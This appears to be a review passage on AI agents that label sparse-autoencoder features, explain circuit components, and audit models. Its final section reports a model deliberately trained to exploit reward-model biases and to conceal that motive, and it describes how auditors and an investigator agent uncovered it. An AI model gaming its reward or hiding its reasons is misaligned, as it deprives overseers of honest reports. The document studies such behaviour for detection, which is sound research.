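An overly narrow label has the opposite problem. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared scoring methods in 2024 and gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only "don't", every sentence written from it will activate the feature, so the label will get a perfect generation score even though it leaves out "won't". A generation score also depends on the instructions to the writer. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) asks for natural, grammatical English sentences of 15 to 30 words, so a correct description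 of a feature for computer code could get a low score.

Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. GPT-5 also produced the one-shot labels, so the difference is not due to the backbone model. The table shows the published scores averaged over the layers.

| Target model | Generation, one-shot | Generation, SAGE | Prediction, one-shot | Prediction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
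| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

On average, the generation score rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the prediction score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generation improved more partly because SAGE spends its whole run writing sentences from a hypothesis and checking whether they activate the feature. The gains did not come simply from making labels too narrow, because that would have lowered the prediction scores. Han and colleagues report that each turn of the loop uses about 26,500 tokens.

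Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a score that penalises both kinds of error. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the explanation, and near misses that should not. With Act as the share of the positive prompts that activate the feature and Bnd as the share of the near misses that don't, the score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

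The "n't" label would lose points on Act, and the label that mentions only "don't" would lose points on Bnd. The paper's own agent, DAFI, scored 91.4% on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its backbone. SAGE scored 78.3%. DAFI has an advantage here because it revises its explanations in response to this same score. Its first guess, before any refinement, is a more telling comparison and scored 82.1%. Refinement therefore added about nine points, and a current model's first attempt scored higher than SAGE's final explanations. A DAFI run uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, including an investigation of how the feature affects the output.

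DAFI can also work without a stored collection of activating texts. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records which tokens activate the feature. Explanations that started from this search scored 72.7% at first and 88.5% after refinement. Image agents could not run an equivalent exhaustive search. However, a two-word template will miss features that need a longer context.

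### Finding a feature before explaining it

A user must tell SAGE which feature to study, but researchers more often start with a topic and a dictionary of thousands of features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system in which a supervisor passes requests to one agent that searches for features and another that explains them.

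The search begins with groups of prompts, for example 500 in each of several languages. The system records every feature's activation on every prompt and groups prompts with similar activations. It then tests statistically whether each feature's activations are higher in one group than in the others. A feature becomes a candidate if the difference is large and remains statistically significant after a correction for the thousands of tests. Finally, a judge model discards candidates that look irrelevant or unspecific. For five language families, the tests produced 8,353 candidates in one layer, and the judge kept 69.

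The same search also works on ordinary neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried it on a small model for Python code in which most of the weights are zero, which makes neurons easier to interpret. An earlier manual analysis had identified four neurons that help the model close quotation marks, and the search found two of them. One of the other two responds to both single and double quotation marks, so a search for differences between the two kinds could not have found it.

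The explaining agent starts from a user's suggestion, an existing label or the top-activating texts stored on Neuronpedia. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures, looks at where the best one is weak, and revises it. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

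Only two of the seven measures, a significance test and Cohen's $d$, use the strength of the feature's response. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of sentences, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Four others use a language model to judge whether the description fits the examples, and the last compares the wording of the description with that of the texts.

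One feature had a one-shot label about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology. The label left out that the texts were in informal French, which all the refined descriptions included. But the scores of these descriptions also show how noisy the tests are. Two nearly identical revisions, both describing colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, have Cohen's $d$ values of 2.24 and −0.72. The negative value means that the test sentences for that description activated the feature less than the controls did. Both descriptions still received a perfect score from the language model that matched descriptions to examples.

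Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often a refined description ranked above the same model's one-shot label. The refined description ranked higher for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms one-shot labelling.

The win rates do not support that conclusion. Each one-shot label is compared with up to four refined ones, and if all five were equally good, a refined label would win 80% of the time. Refined labels win about that often with Gemini and Claude, but much less often with GPT-4o mini. In the largest run, on 1,500 features, GPT-4o mini's one-shot label won 39.1% of the time, while the most successful of the four revisions won 18.1%. Refinement can repair a bad label, as in the French example, but the win rates are not evidence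 that it improves the typical label.

On 26 features with GPT-4o mini, the loop took 13 model calls, about 17,000 tokens and about three minutes per feature, compared with one call, 727 tokens and seven seconds for a one-shot label. This is affordable at less than a cent per feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost about 12 cents per feature with GPT-5.4.

### Neurons with several meanings

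When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single description of it tends to be vague or incomplete. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the description before refining it. GPT-4o first writes a broad account of the texts that activate the neuron most. A second agent breaks this account into separate conditions, each a sentence of the form "This neuron activates when ...". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one to represent each group. For each representative condition, a refinement agent then writes eight new versions, keeps the one with the highest activation-prediction score, and repeats this up to five times.

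NeuronScope's only feedback is the score on existing text. It never writes test sentences, so it cannot check a near miss that the text doesn't contain. It is closer to a fixed pipeline with a search at the end than to SAGE.

NeuronScope found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Some of the meanings overlap. For one Llama neuron, it lists the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), the names of towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two, so the list looks more like uncertainty about one meaning than three separate meanings.

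Refinement raised the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.46 on Llama, from 0.53 to 0.61 on Gemma and from 0.47 to 0.57 on Qwen. The baseline was NeuronScope without its refinement agent, so these gains measure only the effect of refinement. The paper compares the whole system with one-shot labels only through examples, without scores. Some of the gain may also be luck, since the best of 40 candidates will tend to score well on the texts used to choose it, and the paper describes no separate texts for the final score. The paper doesn't report the number of model calls, but a typical Llama neuron has five meanings, and 40 candidates for each make 200 descriptions to write and score.

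### What a feature does to the output

Steering tests whether a feature that responds to certain inputs also affects what the model writes. InterpAgent described one feature of Gemma-2-2B as responding to Spanish and Hispanic culture. Without steering, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and the University of Iowa. With the feature added at high strength, it wrote "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica. With steering, the version of the model trained to follow instructions recommended "España" for a holiday instead of Italy. Steering is optional in InterpAgent, which does not use it to rank hypotheses.

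A feature that detects a concept well may be a poor way to produce it. Tan and colleagues gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and asked them to find the best feature for each one. The agents could send up to 64 texts of their own at a time and see which features fired. At separating texts about the concept from similar texts, the best agent, with Kimi K3 as its backbone, scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for reference features chosen by experts. For steering, a judge model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 4, and the score $S$ is based on how much the feature raised that rating:

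$$S = 25 \, \max\bigl(0,\; q - \max(q_0, q_{\text{rand}})\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the average rating with the feature added, $q_0$ the rating without steering, and $q_{\text{rand}}$ the rating with a random direction of the same length. The factor of 25 scales the result to a range from 0 to 100. The best agent here, which used Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, and the expert features scored 57.8. The agents could only measure activations while they searched, so they had to choose a feature without trying it for steering, whereas some of the expert features came from public collections of features already used for steering. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how well agents would do if they could run steering experiments.

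DAFI tests how a feature affects a model's output. It amplifies the feature in a text that activates it, checks which next tokens become more or less likely, and writes a separate description of the effect. Descriptions are scored on whether they cover the tokens that the feature promotes and exclude those it suppresses. DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a one-shot method that describes output effects using less than 1% as many tokens. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 54.8% on a smaller set of 25 features and used 13.3 million tokens per feature.

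Among the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. For instance, a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" may make words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" accurately describes what activates this feature, but someone who steered with it to make the model write about cats could get affectionate adjectives instead.

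## Explaining the parts of a circuit

A feature's label describes what activates the feature or what it makes the model write. A component of a circuit needs a different kind of explanation, because its job depends on the task and on the other components. The best-known example is the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the published account, one group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this signal to steer the attention of later heads away from both occurrences. A third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it as the prediction. Someone who studied one of these heads without the others could describe what it attends to, but not how that helps the model predict "Mary".

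Two research groups published agents in 2026 that try to explain what each component does in a circuit someone has already located. Haklay and colleagues tested theirs in March on circuits from the research literature. Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, in June on small networks built so that the right answer is known.

### An agent with four tools

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built uses Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. It receives 20 prompts for the task, the name of one component, and the token position at which that component matters. It can then call four functions:

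- The logit lens shows which words the component's output favours.
- The attention function shows how strongly a head attends to each earlier token. It leaves out the marker at the start of the text, which many heads attend to by default, and rescales the other weights.
- The patching function replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt and returns the changes in the model's probabilities.
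- The token function numbers the tokens of a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other three at the right position.

The agent can use all four with its own prompts. Its instructions already include logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts.

Those instructions require the agent to use patching, since the first two tools only let it observe the network. Under the same instructions, the agent takes a drop in the probability of the right answer to mean that the patched component was helping, and a rise to mean that it was interfering. If the probability doesn't change, the result is ambiguous. The component may have no influence on the answer, or its output may carry the same information on both prompts, so the agent has to try other replacement prompts.

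The choice of replacement prompt also determines what the agent can learn from the experiment. Suppose the agent runs the sentence about Mary and John, but takes one head's output from a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Bob gives something away. If the head carries the name itself, "Alice" should become more likely. If it carries only a position, such as "the first of the two names", "Mary" should remain the most likely answer, because it is the first name in the sentence the model is reading.

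The agent revises its three to five hypotheses after each batch of results. No rule sets how much evidence it needs before submitting a final hypothesis.

Haklay and colleagues published parts of a run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers. The initial results showed most of the pattern, with the head putting 81% of its attention at the final "to" on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver, and 87% on "Ryan" when Kenneth was. The agent proposed five explanations. Three of them were that the head attends to the recipient of a gift, to whoever isn't acting, and to names near the start of the sentence. To distinguish between the explanations, the agent replaced giving with other actions ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It also ran a patching experiment.

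The final report describes an attention head that finds the person who isn't performing the action and promotes that person's name after "to". Intervening on the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The head responded differently to companies and other non-human entities. The published description of name movers does not mention this difference.

Another of the report's claims is doubtful. The agent concluded that the head carries positional information rather than the name's identity, because patching did not transfer specific names. But in its own logit-lens results, the head's output promoted the attended name with a probability near 1, which is hard to explain if the output doesn't contain the name. More likely, patching did not transfer names because two other name movers were still copying the original one. The report also says that the head's specialisation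 "makes evolutionary sense", but no experiment had tested this.

Once every component has a description, Claude Opus 4.1 groups them by function. It works from the written descriptions and evidence summaries, runs no new experiments, and must put every component into a group. It handles each token position separately because components that share a function usually work at the same position. The result is a short description of the circuit as a few groups with one job each, the form human researchers tend to publish. Any mistake in a component's description carries over into the grouping, since nothing at this stage could reveal it.

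### The same evidence without an agent

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that people had already explained.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary", in the sentence about the store | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | a year after 1732, in "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
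| Acronyms | "O", after "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | the colour of one of several listed objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | what is in Box F, after a list of boxes and contents | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

They analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total. The one-shot system used the same backbone as the agent but got one fixed batch of results from the same tools.

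GPT-5, the judge model, read each description and picked the published description that matched it best. A component counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the description of the group that the original researchers had put the component in. Haklay and colleagues scored the descriptions of whole groups in a similar way. They also measured, without a judge, how many components each system put in the same groups as the published work did. Neither system consistently matched the published analyses, though both came reasonably close. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, so choosing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage.

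The agent and the one-shot system had much of their evidence in common, since both had attention and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In the run on head 9.9, these results alone were enough to suggest the published role. The agent could then add better-chosen patching experiments and tests on new kinds of sentences.

The scoring gave the agent little credit for precise descriptions or for testing them on new prompts. GPT-5 only had to match the agent's description to one of the two to seven published for a circuit, so a rough description could earn the same score as a precise one. In the greater-than circuit, all the attention heads belong to one published group and all the MLP layers to the other, so a component's type is enough to identify its group. Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison doesn't measure the agent's main strength, testing whether a hypothesis holds beyond the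 original prompts. For example, the agent tested head 9.9 on "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The result could make its description of the head more accurate without changing which published description fits best.

This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't show that the agent's descriptions were better. Someone would have to score both systems on new sentences, as researchers have done for features. The published circuits are also an imperfect test of reasoning, because a backbone model may have memorised the findings.

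### How HyVE tests a hypothesis

HyVE, the agent by Khan and colleagues, works through a circuit one component at a time. Its instructions list the components it has already explained, so later analyses can build on earlier ones. The agent by Haklay and colleagues analyses each component independently.

HyVE divides the work on a component into three stages. In the observation stage, it writes a short plan with the goal, steps, required data and expected result. At this stage, HyVE may only describe the component's behaviour, not intervene on it. HyVE then writes and runs Python code to carry out the plan, and summarises the results in words.

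In the hypothesis stage, the agent proposes a single claim, which should specify what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes to later components. In the validation stage, the agent writes a second plan, this time with at least one intervention such as ablation or patching, and states what should happen if the claim is true. After running the code, it must choose "support" or "refute", and its instructions tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

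When a hypothesis is refuted, the next one must take into account why it failed. HyVE gets three rounds per component and up to five attempts at running code in each stage. If no hypothesis survives the third round, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and moves on. The final account of a circuit can therefore include a claim that HyVE's own experiments did not support.

HyVE has to reach a verdict on each claim, whereas Haklay and colleagues' agent decides for itself when it has seen enough. But HyVE considers only one explanation at a time, so it doesn't have to look for an experiment that would separate two plausible ones. Writing its own code lets HyVE run experiments that four fixed functions could not express, but also introduces programming errors. Both groups provide ready-made functions for common interventions, though HyVE doesn't have to use them.

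After investigating all the components, HyVE assigns each one a tag from a fixed list of roles and writes a one-sentence description of what it does in the task. HyVE sees the list only at this point, so that the available tags can't shape its hypotheses. Finally, it describes how information flows through the circuit and infers what task the network performs. It isn't told the task, but it has had example inputs and outputs from the start.

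### A network that computes a running fraction

One of HyVE's test cases is a two-layer transformer that performs a task called `frac_prevs`. At every position in a sequence of letters, the network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The task comes from Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, who wrote it as a program of three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
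frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The language is RASP, whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. The first line marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. An MLP layer can do this because each mark depends on only one position. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. The last two lines together describe an attention head that attends equally to every position so far.

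For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the head computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix contains the head's attention weights at one position. At the third position, for example, one of the three letters so far is an "x", so the output is 1/3.

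In the network it studied, HyVE had to discover that the MLP layer in layer 0 computes the marks and that head 2 in layer 1 computes the average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, it first compared the MLP layer's output vectors for different letters. The vectors for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for the other letters, while the vectors for "a", "b" and "c" were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. HyVE therefore hypothesised that the layer detects whether a letter is "x".

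To test whether the layer detects "x", HyVE replaced the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the network should treat the "x" as another letter after the first swap, and the other letter as an "x" after the second. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 usually stands for a complete switch. HyVE accepted the hypothesis in the first round, and its description of the layer agreed with the correct one. It also correctly described the task as outputting the proportion of tokens so far that equal "x".

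The attention head was harder. In the description that Khan and colleagues discuss, HyVE correctly reported that the head gathers the marks from earlier positions into a running fraction. But it added that the head attends preferentially to positions that contain an "x". This sounds plausible for a head that counts "x"s, and it can't be right. Suppose the head gave each "x" $w$ times as much weight as any other letter. After $n$ letters, $k$ of them "x", the weighted average of the marks would be

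$$\frac{wk}{wk + (n-k)}$$

This equals the correct fraction $k/n$ only when $w = 1$, unless the letters so far are all "x" or contain no "x". With $w = 3$, the third output for "x a c" would be 3/5 instead of 1/3. The head has to give the other letters the same weight as "x" because they make up the rest of the denominator. Printing the head's attention weights would have revealed the mistake, but switching the head off would not, because that would disrupt the fraction under either description. The description received half marks.

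### Networks trained to follow a program

Khan and colleagues could identify that mistake because they knew how the network was supposed to work. They know this for every network in their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, because of two earlier projects.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines the role of each component, but the networks are unnaturally tidy. The compiled version of `frac_prevs` has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the token is "x", and the last holds the answer. An agent could read the roles off almost directly. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool might exploit this tidiness, and recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

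To get more realistic networks with the same known structure, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. Matching outputs would not be enough, since the new network could compute the fraction in some other way. So the training also matches the effects of interventions. Let $H$ be the compiled network and $N$ the new one, and let $I(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of network $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it would have on input $s$. Training reduces two losses, along with the ordinary error on the task:

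$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(I(H, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\bigr)$$

Here $\Pi(V)$ is the component of $N$ assigned to do the job of $V$, $U$ is a component of $N$ with no assigned job, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$.

For `frac_prevs`, suppose that $b$ is "a a c" and $s$ is "x a c". The correct output for $b$ is 0, 0, 0. If the compiled network takes its marks from $s$ instead, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3. The first loss trains the new network to produce the same fractions when its own MLP layer takes its output from $s$. The second loss trains it to keep the output at 0, 0, 0 when the value of a spare attention head is changed, so that no spare head contributes to the result.

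Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both kinds of intervention had the right effect on 100% of validation tests. The new `frac_prevs` network has a weight distribution much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled network does. But the second loss keeps spare components inactive only on inputs like those in training, so an agent that tests a network on unusual inputs may find effects missing from the reference explanation.

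Khan and colleagues traced each component in 84 of these networks to the line of the program it carries out. This gave them 163 components, each with a written description and one of five tags. The networks perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching.

| Tag | Role | Type of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | detects a property of one input and outputs a yes-or-no signal | MLP layer | 15 |
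| Mapper | transforms the value at each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more signals into one | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | summarises many positions, as a count or a fraction | attention head | 32 |
| Router | copies content from one position to another | attention head | 11 |

### HyVE's scores

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on the whole benchmark with four backbones. Tag accuracy is the share of components with the right tag. For description quality, a judge model scores each description 0, 1 or 2, and the average is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Task accuracy is the share of networks whose task HyVE described correctly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged every description, and the lower of their two scores counted.

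| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | $34 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | run on own hardware |

The judges' scores appear sound. On a sample of 68 descriptions, they agreed well with the scores of human raters who did not know which backbone had produced each description. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE three times on 31 of the networks. Gemini again had the highest task accuracy and Qwen the lowest, with standard deviations of 0.05 or less. The 0.01 difference between Claude and Gemini in description quality is too small to be meaningful.

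The tag accuracy scores are less impressive than they look because a component's type narrows down its possible tags. All the attention heads in the benchmark are aggregators or routers, and all the MLP layers have one of the other three tags. A program that called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would correctly tag 104 of the 163 components, a score of 0.64, without running a network. Qwen scored 0.67. Claude scored 0.79, which is clearly better, but only about 25 more correct tags than this rule would get.

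Task accuracy has a different problem, because HyVE can often work out the task from the examples alone. Someone who sees that "c x a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 can guess that the network computes a running fraction without inspecting it. HyVE's instructions even tell it to trust the examples over its findings about the components if the two conflict. Identifying the task correctly is therefore weak evidence that HyVE has understood the circuit. This may partly explain why Gemini scored 0.83 for tasks and only 0.59 for descriptions.

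Description quality is the best measure of whether HyVE can explain components. Partly right descriptions, like the one of the attention head in `frac_prevs`, count for half, so a score of 0.59 does not mean that 59% of the descriptions were right. Even with the best backbones, HyVE wholly or partly misdescribed a large share of components, in networks far simpler than any language model in use. Khan and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the validation stage, where some tests did not check the claim and some code failed to run.

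### Locating circuits and explaining larger ones

Both agents start with a given list of components. HyVE's instructions state that these components have been identified as causally relevant, so HyVE never has to check whether a component matters. In a real investigation, the list might leave out an important head or include one that does nothing. The agent would then explain an incomplete circuit or look for a role that doesn't exist.

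An agent could in principle also locate the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists circuit discovery among the methods an agent could call as a tool, but neither of these agents can call it. *MechRL* (2026) automates circuit discovery separately. Existing methods start from scratch for every new behaviour, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to train a single program that removes connections from a network one at a time. The reward depends on interventions that test whether the remaining circuit still accounts for the behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the program also found circuits for behaviours outside its training set. The program is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense, and it does not explain the circuits in words.

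HyVE's circuits are also very small, with 1.94 components on average and never more than ten, while the entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B has 64 heads. Cost would probably not prevent explaining larger circuits, since the run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 90 cents per component. Larger circuits are harder to explain because more of the components interact and several may do the same job. If one name mover is switched off, others can still copy the name, so an agent that tests heads one by one may conclude that none of them matters much.

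Naturally trained models also contain kinds of components that the benchmark lacks. Lindner and colleagues point out that many components in real language models make certain next words somewhat more or less likely, an effect that RASP programs cannot express. For example, the circuit for Mary and John includes heads that lower the probability of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against overconfident predictions. No component in AgenticInterpBench could do this. Each of the benchmark's networks also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues note that such networks have too few features to show superposition, whereas a head in a real language model may do unrelated jobs on other text.

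Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on one circuit in a naturally trained model, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The results depended heavily on HyVE's backbone model. Haklay and colleagues' six circuits all come from naturally trained models, but the only answers available for comparison are those that human researchers published.

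## Searching a language model for a hidden goal

The agents described so far study a neuron, feature or component that somebody has already chosen. An investigator agent instead searches a whole language model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Nobody tells it what to look for, so it must first find a hypothesis worth testing.

Researchers can measure how well such a search works only if they already know what is wrong with the model. In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports such a game played by human researchers. Four months later, Anthropic published an agent that could play it.

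### The planted goal

Chatbot training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model imitates human judgement and makes mistakes, so a chatbot with information about those mistakes could get high scores for bad answers.

Anthropic made up 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the biases as fact. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52.

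The five held-out biases test whether the model learned a general goal or 47 separate habits, since a model with only those habits would have no obvious reason to exploit five more biases. Anthropic tested the model on these five and on new biases introduced only during testing, and reports that the model tends to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. The new biases are the better test because the synthetic documents also described language models exploiting the original biases, including the held-out five, so the model could have imitated what it had read.

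At first, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, which would have made the game too easy. Anthropic therefore trained it never to admit the reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### Four teams of researchers

Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them had access to a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models, and identify the 52 biases.

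Of the four teams, only the three with access to the training data found the hidden goal. By chatting with the model, auditors found many odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe, but not the reason for them. When auditors asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they began its answer with text ending in "I should remember not to mention", it sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents about the biases. They could then read the list of biases in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

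In the best-performing team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model prompts like "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one that was most active on texts about reward-model biases. Anthropic later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the documents equally well from the same sentence without looking inside the model. This suggests that the autoencoder worked because the prompt was close in meaning to the documents, not because it exposed something the model was hiding.

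Features were more useful than search when the auditor started from a behaviour. A search for training documents that resemble a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward-model biases, and by switching them on and off, Anthropic confirmed that they made the model add chocolate. A feature can connect a behaviour to its cause even when texts about the two look nothing alike. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the four teams.

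### An agent plays the game

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can replay it with an empty memory as often as researchers need to measure a success rate and compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced an investigator agent partly for this reason. The agent was built on a Claude model and could chat with the target, search the training data and inspect sparse-autoencoder features. Anthropic also built two companion agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other red-teams a model through hundreds of conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

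In one published excerpt, the investigator agent uses its interpretability tools and hypothesizes that the target recommends bottled water too often. To test this, it asks for advice on a trip to Switzerland, where bottled water would be an odd recommendation because the tap water is safe to drink. The agent writes "BINGO!" when the target recommends packing bottled water.

The agent follows the same loop as in the experiments on single features, except that it tests the behaviour of the whole model. The test was well chosen, but one answer proves little without a comparison. The agent could have asked an ordinary version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the same question to check whether it gives different advice. Even a confirmed habit of recommending bottled water is only one of dozens of behaviours that the agent has to trace to a common cause.

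### A complete run

Anthropic also published a full run of 781 turns, which it labels a win. In this run the agent used no interpretability tools. It had these instead:

- Chat tools sent the target single questions or longer conversations, with or without a system prompt.
- A prefill tool wrote the first words of the target's answer.
- A raw query sent text outside the chat format.
- Two search tools covered the training data, one by exact wording and one by meaning.
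- A memory directory held the agent's notes.

The agent checked the memory directory, found it empty and created a log. In the first entry, it recorded what it already knew, which was that the target had "intentional alignment issues" and that its training had ended with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The agent's task was to find the root cause of these issues and every behaviour that followed from it. It first sent the target "Hello! How are you today?" and then worked through one subject after another, noting whatever looked odd.

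By turn 30, the agent had hypothesised that reward-model training had given the target a commercial bias. It kept cataloguing behaviours for almost a hundred more turns before it looked for their source in the training data. At turn 126, a search for the odd patterns returned more than 175 matches and a fictional study that the documents cite as "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024". Six turns later, less than a fifth of the way through the run, the agent concluded that the target had learned its behaviour from fictional research, which was close to the right answer.

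The rest of the run added detail to the agent's explanation but made it worse. At turn 606, semantic search found documents describing more than 25 further behaviours. But at turn 738, the agent noticed odd content in answers about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that there had to be other fabricated sources, because no study of reward models would cover such subjects. The odd content has a simpler explanation, since a model that adds atomic numbers wherever chemistry comes up will also add them to an answer about bees, even if no training document mentions bees.

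In its final report, the agent blames "extensive, coordinated fabricated content" across almost all areas of knowledge, with 95% confidence. The fictional research on reward models is now only one of four sources. Its statement of the root cause does not mention that the target is trying to earn high scores, the goal Anthropic had planted.

The report also lists 139 behaviours. Some match what Anthropic planted, such as chocolate in savoury recipes. Others are common in chatbots, such as giving several examples when one would do, and a few describe the investigation more than the target. Even if the list includes all 52 biases, at least 87 entries are something else. A reader would know where to look in the training data, but would have to sort the planted behaviours from the rest.

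### How often the agent wins

The investigator agent won 13% of single runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Three of the four human teams won, but the comparison is not fair because there were so few teams and each had been given one of the behaviours as a clue.

The rate also depends on what counts as a win. Under Anthropic's scoring for a later version of the game, a report wins if it shows that the target has learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by finding the training documents that describe them. The report doesn't have to list all the biases, as the human teams did. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the 2025 scoring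 gave too little credit to reports that drew the same conclusion from the model's internals. The 13% may therefore be slightly too low for runs that used such evidence.

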